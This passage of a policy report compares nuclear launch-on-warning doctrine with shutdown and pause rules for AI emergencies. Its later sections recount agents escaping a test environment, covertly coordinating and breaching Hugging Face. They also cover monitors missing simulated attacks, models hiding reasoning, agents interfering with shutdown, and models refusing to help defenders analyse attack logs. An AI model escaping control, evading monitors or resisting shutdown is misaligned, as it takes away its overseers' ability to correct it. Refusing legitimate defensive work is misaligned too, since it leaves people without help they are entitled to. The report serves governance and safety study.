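Reformers worry most about a launch on a false warning. De-alerting would protect against that mistake even if the president, the advisers and the sensors were all wrong. For example, if technicians had locked a safety switch inside each silo, they would have to visit every silo to unlock the switches before a launch, and by then it would be obvious that no warheads had landed.

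Critics of de-alerting worry that a crisis could start a race to put missiles back on alert. If Russia and the United States had both taken their missiles off alert, whichever country restored its own first could, for some hours, attack missiles that could not be fired. Each would therefore have a reason to start early. Satellites might detect technicians arriving at the silos, which would give the other country a reason to hurry. A president might also delay restoring the missiles for fear of provoking an attack, leaving them exposed.

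Reformers reply that winning the race would be worth little while the loser still had submarines at sea. They would also make the process slow and open to inspection, so that neither side could finish by surprise. No two countries have had such a race with missiles, so nobody knows who is right. Bombers are too slow to be a good comparison, although both sides have kept them off alert for most of the period since 1991 and would need to prepare them in a crisis.

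William Perry, a former secretary of defense, proposed avoiding the problem by scrapping the silo missiles, since a president would then have no missiles to save by firing early. Huessy describes and opposes this proposal in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*. He also mentions the complaint that the missiles serve only to draw Russian fire onto 400 silos and 45 launch centres. Many defenders of the missiles consider this an advantage, because an enemy would need 800 warheads to aim two at each silo and could not disarm the United States with a small attack. Those 800 explosions would also spread fallout over much of the country.

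Removing the silo missiles would leave the country more dependent on submarines. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could help an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers, which would make a first strike more tempting. He does not claim that anyone can do this yet. The case for scrapping the silo missiles depends partly on whether submarines will remain hard to find.

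Defenders of alert disagree about why it is useful. Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* values the silo missiles because they can respond more promptly than the rest of the arsenal. Huessy argues that the United States would ride out almost any attack, and that its forces are arranged "so we can always wait". If that is true, speed has little value after an attack has begun. The two positions are compatible if the purpose of speed is to deter, because an enemy cannot be sure that the president will wait. On this view, readiness can deter an attack without committing the president to launch.

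Falcone and colleagues doubt that the threat is so easy to ignore. They argue that as long as the option exists, even doing nothing is a deliberate choice that the president has to make within minutes. Blair and Butler predicted similar pressure. Huessy, by contrast, relies partly on former military leaders who told him the country would ride out an attack.

Reformers and defenders also differ on how many silo missiles would survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survived. If Russia aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead has an independent probability *p* of destroying its target, the formula used earlier for the first SIOP gives an expected 400(1 − *p*)² survivors.

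| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive two warheads each |
|---|---|
| 29% | About 200 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 16 |

So for hundreds to survive this attack, Russian warheads would have to be quite inaccurate or unreliable, or Russia would have to send fewer of them. Falcone and colleagues' second argument does not require so many survivors. Many Russian silos would be empty after the attack, so the United States would have fewer targets left to hit. According to one analysis they cite, it would have more warheads per remaining target than before the attack.

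### Decide under attack

Winnefeld, the retired NORAD commander, proposed "decide under attack", which would change the president's choice without changing the missiles. When a warning arrives, the president could order a strike for the forces to carry out later. The order would remain valid if the president then died or lost contact, and the president could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false.

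Launch on warning addresses two fears, losing the silo missiles and losing the ability to give an order. The proposed delayed order addresses only the second. Like Perimeter's reserve command post, it raises the action threshold for launching at once, as long as the president trusts that the order will get through.

Falcone and colleagues support the proposal but mention a weakness. An enemy might fake an attack on several systems, persuade the president to order a delayed strike, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They expect the delay and the surviving communication channels to prevent a disaster. They also suggest a version that waits for further evidence, such as more sensor reports or confirmation that weapons have landed, so that the strike would not go ahead by default.

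| President's order after the warning | False warning, contact lost | Real attack, president killed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | War by mistake | Retaliation, including silo missiles |
| Launch later unless cancelled | War by mistake | Retaliation with surviving forces |
| Launch later only after confirmed explosions | No launch | Retaliation with surviving forces |
| No order | No launch | Retaliation only if a successor can order it |

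The version that requires confirmed explosions is much safer, and the United States already has equipment that could support it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a network of satellite sensors that reports nuclear explosions and a separate system that detects launches. It relies on a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that may since have been replaced. An accidental or terrorist explosion could still satisfy the condition, so the order would need to require more than a single detonation.

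This arrangement resembles Eisenhower's predelegation, but it leaves the commanders less to decide. The president chooses the response during the emergency, with at least some information about it, and the commanders only have to establish that the conditions are met. However, someone must reach the president first. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, when a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his nuclear code card in them, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin.

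### AI in the warning system

People disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear command. Thirty specialists and officials at a Washington workshop in February 2025 broadly agreed that it was already in use, mainly for early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Much of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI, because the workshop participants counted older software that follows fixed rules, such as programs that combine data from several command centres.

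The military wants to do more with AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority. The 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends using AI for planning and predicting when equipment needs repair, and to strengthen human oversight. Specialists at the workshop were fairly comfortable with using AI for tasks where people have time to check the results. They worried more about software that predicts an enemy's behaviour or helps leaders choose a response.

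Better software could reduce false alarms, but there are few real attacks to train it on. Falcone and colleagues point out that engineers would have to rely largely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. According to the 2011 STRATCOM instruction, operators can adjust how often any sensor system produces anomalous reports, but these "can never be eliminated".

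AI could also affect the list of options. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure a list that omits more creative solutions. Planners in Omaha showed that a list can mislead a president without any AI, but they prepared theirs over months, and a civilian with enough authority could have inspected it. Nobody could do much to inspect a list written during the attack.

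### Promises to keep a human in the loop

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised some form of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The table uses the texts collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Country | Statement | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
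| United States | 2022 review, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom, France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
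| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on use |

A promise that covers "informing" the president's decision, as well as the decision itself, should apply to software that sorts sensor data or summarizes an attack. Without that word, the promise would allow a machine to do everything up to the president's briefing. Congress used narrower language in the defence act for 2025, which requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

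SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports little clarity on what "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean. In the usual American definition, a person in the loop must select and authorize each target, while a person on the loop can only step in to stop the weapon. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the United States and China had done anything to carry out their 2024 statement.

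A government that kept the promises could not build the dangerous, automatic version of Perimeter. But humans were also in the loop during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and they were useful because they could compare the warning with the sensors. War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems whether or not a person makes the final decision.

### Two minutes and a summary

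Falcone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sergeant in 2028. His screen shows a warning of an incoming missile, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate it. On the old equipment he would have looked at the raw sensor data, but the new software doesn't show it, so he has almost no basis for approving or rejecting the warning.

How much his approval is worth depends on whether he would have approved a false warning too. If the odds that the warning is real are *O* before he looks at it, his approval changes them to

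*O* × P(approves if real) / P(approves if false).

In the earlier case, two sensors agree and the warning is as likely to be real as false. If the sergeant sees only the summary, suppose he approves 99 percent of real warnings and 95 percent of false ones. His approval then raises the chance that the warning is real from 50 to 51 percent. If he could check separate data, and still approved 99 percent of real warnings but only 1 percent of false ones, his approval would raise that chance to 99 percent. Either way, a human is in the loop and the president hears that a trained officer has confirmed the attack.

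People tend to trust machines more than they should, which is called automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' report mentions research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. A warning system encourages this bias because it correctly reports "no attack" almost all the time. Its operators see it succeed every day for years, but they learn very little from this about how often it is right when it reports an attack. They may also lose the skill to question it.

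AI could help the sergeant if it gave him something to check. It might show which sensors had detected nothing, or that the number of missiles was not changing as it would in a real attack. A well-designed system could do this faster than the officers of 1980 did. But he would still need a separate source of data, and permission to report that he was unsure.

Participants at the workshop hoped that AI would give leaders more time, but also worried that faster analysis would lead them to decide sooner. The organizers recommended comparing AI with changes in doctrine before adopting AI. Changing doctrine is likely to be the better option where the aim is to give the president time. Faster software might save a few minutes of a half-hour warning, but a president who trusted that a delayed order would get through could wait until the warheads had either landed or failed to appear.

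## Prepared responses to AI emergencies, 2024–2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot". OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in, so they had far more time than a president would have after a missile warning.

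### Six weeks of signs

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports agents probing the network. On-call staff trace this to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
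| 5 July | A second alert follows the crash of the software store that the agents were misusing. Staff take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials online and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
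| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

By 27 June the on-call staff had worked out that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the test asked agents to break into software, so behaviour that looked like an attack may have seemed normal. On 5 July the staff found that the agents had taken over the store with an administrator's powers. They closed the security holes they knew about and let the tests start again two days later. The leaders of the response still did not understand that there was a message board or why it was important, although others in the company had seen it in May and June.

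A faster alarm would have made little difference in those weeks, because people had already noticed the signs but had no firm rule about whom to tell or what should make them stop. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much blame follows. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

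Stopping the model also took longer than deciding to stop it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the model's family. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July staff found another saved copy from the same family still running.

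### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new procedure in August. Software monitors what the agents do and reads their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. If the software finds something dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. When an alert is among the most severe, they have thirty minutes from the page to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever triggered it.

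The thirty minutes start when the monitoring tools send an alert, not when an agent misbehaves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the tools should send this alert within thirty minutes of detecting a problem. An agent could therefore have an hour between detection and the pause, plus the time the software took to detect the problem.

On 27 June the staff had no proof that the test was dangerous, and it continued. The important change in the new rule is that responders who are unsure should pause the activity, and they need evidence to let it run. A paused training run can start again later, so a doubtful alert is a good enough reason to pause one.

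The rule still relies on people. OpenAI has described what responders should do after a page, but not any automatic stop if nobody answers. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the need for someone to answer, but also the person who might recognize a false alarm. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described the thirty-minute rule and the long-term goal in the same terms.

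OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a response within an hour would have been fast enough. The claim is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favours the software, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

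It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The agents really were probing the network, so that alert was not false in the ordinary sense, but the staff found an explanation for it and misjudged how serious it was. Responders could make the same mistake today by treating an explained alert as false or by not classing it as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules address the failures of May and June more directly than the thirty-minute limit does.

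Rules of this kind don't help if monitoring misses the problem. Before the incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not the tests in which the agents escaped. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, which may be much better at cyberattacks, the requirement also covers everyday use with tools.

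Anthropic, a rival developer, has published figures on how much a monitor can miss. Axios reports that the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed twenty every time. More runs would probably not have caught those twenty, because the monitor seems to have missed them for the same reason each time. The attacks were meant to be hard to catch, so the monitor might do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But an agent that wanted to avoid a pause would have a reason to act in ways that are similarly hard to catch.

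Another weakness of chain-of-thought monitoring is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

According to Forlini, OpenAI expected the new controls to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold after that. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to clear alerts quickly, so it matters whether the people who clear them are also responsible for the release date.

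Other developers are building switches for agents that customers already use. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it does not depend on the agent obeying an order to stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a similar control into the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would need a valid licence to run, so cutting off the licence would take away the agent's computing power. Engineers would first have to strengthen existing versions of the technology against tampering, and every country with such chips would have to take part.

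### The AI Kill Switch Act

Companies choose these measures themselves and can drop them, but Congress has considered making some of them compulsory. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) presented it as a way to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems.

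The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if a company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down entirely.

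The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
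- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

The secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The bill also tells the department to consider requiring companies to be able to take smaller steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would carry out the order, because the government would have no switch of its own, as Anadolu Agency explains. The company would also have to preserve the weights so that a shutdown could be reversed.

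The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, though a model hiding something from its monitors would count as one even if it had not yet hurt anyone. A bigger problem is that the secretary might learn of an incident late, because companies would have fifteen days to report it after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a fifteen-day limit starting then would have run until 4 August. The bill also sets no deadline for the secretary's decision, so it allows emergency orders but does not ensure that anyone could issue one quickly.

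Once issued, an order would keep the system off by default. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within sixty days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a stop that officials meant to be brief could continue because nobody ended it.

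A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. For a company earning $500 million a year from a model, the maximum fine would be about fifteen times the model's revenue. A company earning well over $7.3 billion a year could in principle pay the fine and keep the model running, although the attorney general could then ask a court to intervene.

The Act might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although its sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI had also never offered the main model involved to customers. Arguably, the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, but government lawyers would not want to have to argue that during an emergency. The draft's printing stamp is dated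 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors cannot have had OpenAI's escaped agents in mind when they wrote that text.

### Who would hold the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

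Paul thought the requirement was too broad and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could mean more delay. Eight days later Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name.

A company knows its own systems far better than a government department does, and can act without a formal finding that an incident has occurred. But it loses money when it shuts down a popular product. In June and July, OpenAI had the practical power to stop its tests, but the on-call staff decided not to. Kennedy's bill would guarantee that a company could shut down a model, but it would not have changed that decision.

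California debated the same requirement earlier. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that gives no one new power to order a shutdown. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

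| Measure | Who decides on a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security, after a covered incident | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | Blocked from fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Not yet settled in law | Introduced in the House on 24 September 2026 |
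| California's SB 53 | The company, which must report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

Lieu wanted his bill passed before early January 2027, when unpassed bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced. He may have a better chance after that, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats also won control of both chambers in that month's elections, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

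Congress could also weaken what the states have done. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting requirements on AI developers. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules would.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, without a kill switch law, the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline for eighteen days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said the Commerce Department used the controls because Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, were so good at cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

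So the government restricted the models because of what somebody might do with them, not in response to a loss of control. The triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act do not cover this situation, because the Act counts a dangerous capability as a covered incident only if the system conceals it or causes one of the listed harms. Lieu nonetheless cited both models as evidence that the country needed his bill.

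OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*, a technology blog post, quotes an account in which the White House gave Anthropic's executives less than ninety minutes to take down their newest model. That figure needs better support. If it is right, the company had much less time to prepare its customers than the government took to lift the restriction.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after adding one filter, which blocked a single technique for finding security holes. Officials and engineers may have needed the eighteen days to find out which technique was the problem and whether a filter would block it, so the government may not have been able to ask for the filter at the start and leave the rest of the model running. A broad stop is the natural choice when people know that a system is dangerous but not which part of it. The disruption then depends on how quickly they can narrow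 the stop.

One drawback was that the best model people could still use came from China. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, held the top positions among accessible models while Fable 5 was offline. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so an American order can move users to a system that no American official can switch off. This can work against the policy's aim of keeping dangerous capabilities under control.

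In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Hugging Face asked it and an older Anthropic model to analyse the records of the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Both refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A nationwide stop could cause the same problem on a larger scale by taking away a tool that defenders need to deal with the emergency.

Little public evidence exists on the cost to ordinary businesses. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows built around a model could fail overnight, and advises companies not to depend on a single provider. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because many rely on the same few models. Both men's companies sell security products, and they were predicting future harm rather than measuring the effects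 of the June suspension. The suspension shows that the country could manage without one leading model for eighteen days while others remained available. It is weak evidence of what would happen if an order stopped several models at once, or came after hospitals and power companies had handed more of their work to AI.

ITPro also cites a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79 percent of whom worked for organizations with no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. A model's developer may therefore be able to cut off an agent faster than the business using it can, but without knowing what the agent was in the middle of doing.

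### When nobody holds the switch

All these arrangements depend on a known company still controlling the computers running the system. RAND, an American research organization that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, has looked at emergencies in which this might not be true.

In 2025 its European branch published a study of preparedness for losing control of an AI system. It divided the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. Developers and governments had no agreed list of warning signs and no settled procedure for passing them on. The long delay in the Hugging Face incident a year later came at the escalation step, which fits this diagnosis well.

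RAND has also run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior officials advising the president in the first hours of a crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) In one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", cyberattacks disrupt essential services and kill people, and the players do not know at first whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible.

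The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. An official who suspects a foreign government can threaten to retaliate, but a threat probably does nothing to a runaway program, and stopping the program may require that same government's help. A prepared response that assumed the wrong attacker could therefore make matters worse. Exercises like this cannot show what real officials would do, because the designers choose the scenario and the players' mistakes have no real consequences. They are more useful for finding out what the players try to use but do not have.

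One way to prepare for a crisis whose cause is unknown is capability-based planning, a method from defence policy that the RAND analyst Paul Davis helped to develop. Planners who use it do not write a separate plan for each enemy. They work out which abilities would be useful against many different threats, then build as many of these as they can afford. For an AI emergency, the abilities might include:

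- a team that can quickly work out what an AI system has been doing
- a telephone number at each AI company that somebody answers at night
- a line to foreign governments
- hospitals and power stations that can run without the affected network

All of these would be worth having whether the attacker was a program or a person. A prepared response also requires a government to decide who may use them and on what evidence.

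The most extreme case is an AI system that has copied itself onto computers around the world. In a 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three ways to fight such a system. A government could explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, and the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Governments could try to shut down the global internet. Or engineers could release other AI programs to compete with the runaway system for computing power or to find and destroy it.

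Vermeer found that none of the three options was reliable and that all could do enormous damage. An electromagnetic pulse would cut off electricity to hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, and might still miss some copies of the AI system. Someone would also have to launch nuclear missiles without alarming the other nuclear powers. An AI program built to hunt another could itself get out of control. An internet shutdown would not physically destroy anything, but no single authority can order one because the internet is made up of thousands of separately run networks. It would also disconnect the people coordinating the response, unless they had already set up another way to communicate.

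## What carries over from missiles to AI

Detonating nuclear weapons to stop a runaway AI system would be as irreversible as launching missiles on warning. Pausing a training run is more like launching bombers, which can be recalled, because engineers can restart the run from a saved copy. Deciding in advance may therefore make sense for a pause but be a mistake for a nuclear detonation.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares missiles with AI feature by feature to assess whether threats against a rival's AI project would deter as nuclear threats do. The table applies the same method to whether a company should decide in advance when to pause a training run. The judgements in the table and the worked numbers later on are this report's own unless attributed to a named author.

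| Feature | Firing missiles on warning | Pausing one training run | Case for deciding the pause in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | No | Yes, from a saved copy | Stronger |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The missiles stay in their silos | The AI agent keeps working | Stronger |
| How good is the warning? | Separate sensors track a physical object | Monitors read behaviour that people can interpret in several ways | Weaker |
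| Do people know the deadline? | Yes, about thirty minutes | No | Stronger |
| Does acting early prevent the harm? | No, the warheads still land | Often | Stronger |
| Can an opponent exploit the rule? | Yes, but it risks a nuclear strike | Yes, cheaply | Weaker |

A reversible stop may also be more likely to work. Amelie Knecht and three colleagues tested whether AI agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. According to the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, the 17 models they tested interfered in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, against 8.4 percent of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Telling the agents not to interfere made it less common but did not eliminate it. The tests were artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to real systems, but the results are another reason for a company to pause a model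 instead of deleting it.

The default matters because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a nuclear weapon is inert, so if officers cannot agree about a warning, their own missiles do nothing. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment keeps acting while people argue. If nobody answers an alert, the missiles should therefore stay where they are, but the training run should stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this principle to safety equipment: an automatic cut-off should disconnect the system if someone or something tampers with the cut-off.

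Pausing an AI agent can prevent the harm itself, as shooting down a bomber could, whereas launching silo missiles on warning only gets them out before they are destroyed in their silos. But if the agent has already copied itself to someone else's computers, pausing the original may achieve very little.

A president who knows that the warheads will land in twenty-five minutes can use some of that time to check whether the warning is real. People watching an AI agent don't know whether they have six weeks, as OpenAI's staff did, or a few seconds. Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people make decisions. This uncertainty is a good reason to take a small step at once, but a much weaker reason to take a drastic one, because there may turn out to be plenty of time.

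A precise rule is harder to write for AI than for missiles because the warnings are less reliable. A satellite and a radar seldom make the same mistake, but two AI monitors may well do so if both read a model's written reasoning. There is also no long record of real AI emergencies to learn from. Requiring different kinds of evidence, such as network traffic as well as text, could help, but a company would still have trouble writing a trigger that a tired engineer could apply without argument.

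### The threshold for a pause

The action threshold worked out earlier for missiles, *F* / (*F* + *M*), applies to any response. For a training run, *F* is the harm from a needless pause and *M* is the harm from missing an emergency that a pause would have stopped. If *M* is 10,000 times *F*, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent.

In the earlier example, a satellite alarm in an ordinary year had about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. For an equally reliable AI alarm, that probability would be ten times the threshold for a pause. If a needless pause counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss is 10 from carrying on and just under 1 from pausing. The same 0.1 percent would be far too low to justify firing missiles, which required about 95 percent.

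The answer depends on the assumed ratio of 10,000 between the damage from an emergency and the cost of a pause. If a day's pause costs a company $1 million in idle computers and lost time, that ratio implies an emergency that does $10 billion of damage. If the worst plausible damage were $100 million, the figure in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the ratio would be 100 and the threshold for pausing about 1 percent. The company should then ignore an alarm with a 0.1 percent chance of being real. Such an alarm justifies a pause only if the emergency would cost at least about a thousand times as much as the pause.

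*M* includes only the harm that the pause would prevent. If a pause would come in time in only one emergency out of ten, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, and the same alarm is barely worth acting on. Detecting a problem early can therefore matter as much as detecting it reliably.

### When stopping does harm

A false alarm does more harm when hospitals or power grids depend on the model. Engineers can switch the model back on, but that does not undo what happened to patients while it was off. The table keeps the loss from a missed AI emergency at 10,000 and varies the loss from a false alarm. The missile figures are the earlier ones. They are in different units, but only the ratio between the two losses matters.

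| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss it prevents if the alarm is real | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one training run | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Shut down a widely used model, with backups ready | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Shut down the same model without backups | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Cut off power or networks across a country | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Fire silo missiles on warning | 100 | 5 | 95% |

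A rule to stop an AI system whenever there is doubt is sensible for a training run but reckless for a system that runs a power grid, where stopping could black out hospitals. If a government applied one rule to every AI system, it would either pause experiments too rarely or cause such blackouts too often.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that authorities should restrict critical infrastructure only once the damage from the incident exceeds a set level, roughly equal to the damage the restrictions would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but the damage so far is a poor guide to how much the restrictions would prevent, because the system may be about to do much more damage or may already have done most of it. It would be better to compare the damage from the restrictions with the damage still to come, multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real.

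Backups such as spare hospital equipment cut the threshold in the table from 9 percent to 1 percent. They reduce the loss from a shutdown, so officials can justify stopping an AI system on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher gives no numbers but also argues that leaders who know the country can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one when they should. Missile submarines had the opposite effect because they reduced the loss from waiting, which let leaders wait for stronger evidence before launching.

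### Staff who stop believing the alarm

If an alarm has a 0.1 percent chance of being real, 999 out of 1,000 alarms are false. The formula still justifies a pause each time because it treats each alarm separately. But engineers will remember the last fifty false alarms, and they may start to clear alerts without reading them or quietly raise the threshold for sending one.

Suppose a sensitive alarm catches 99 percent of emergencies and gives 999 false alerts for each real emergency, while a stricter alarm catches 80 percent and gives 99 false alerts. As before, a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 10,000.

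| Alarm and staff | Cost of needless pauses | Expected loss from missed emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm, staff act on every alert | 999 | 100 | 1,099 |
| Strict alarm, staff act on every alert | 99 | 2,000 | 2,099 |
| Sensitive alarm, staff ignore half the alerts | About 500 | 5,050 | About 5,550 |

The sensitive alarm is better for the company than the strict one only if staff ignore no more than about 11 percent of its alerts. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure its own by recording how often staff override an alert and how long they look at it before overriding it.

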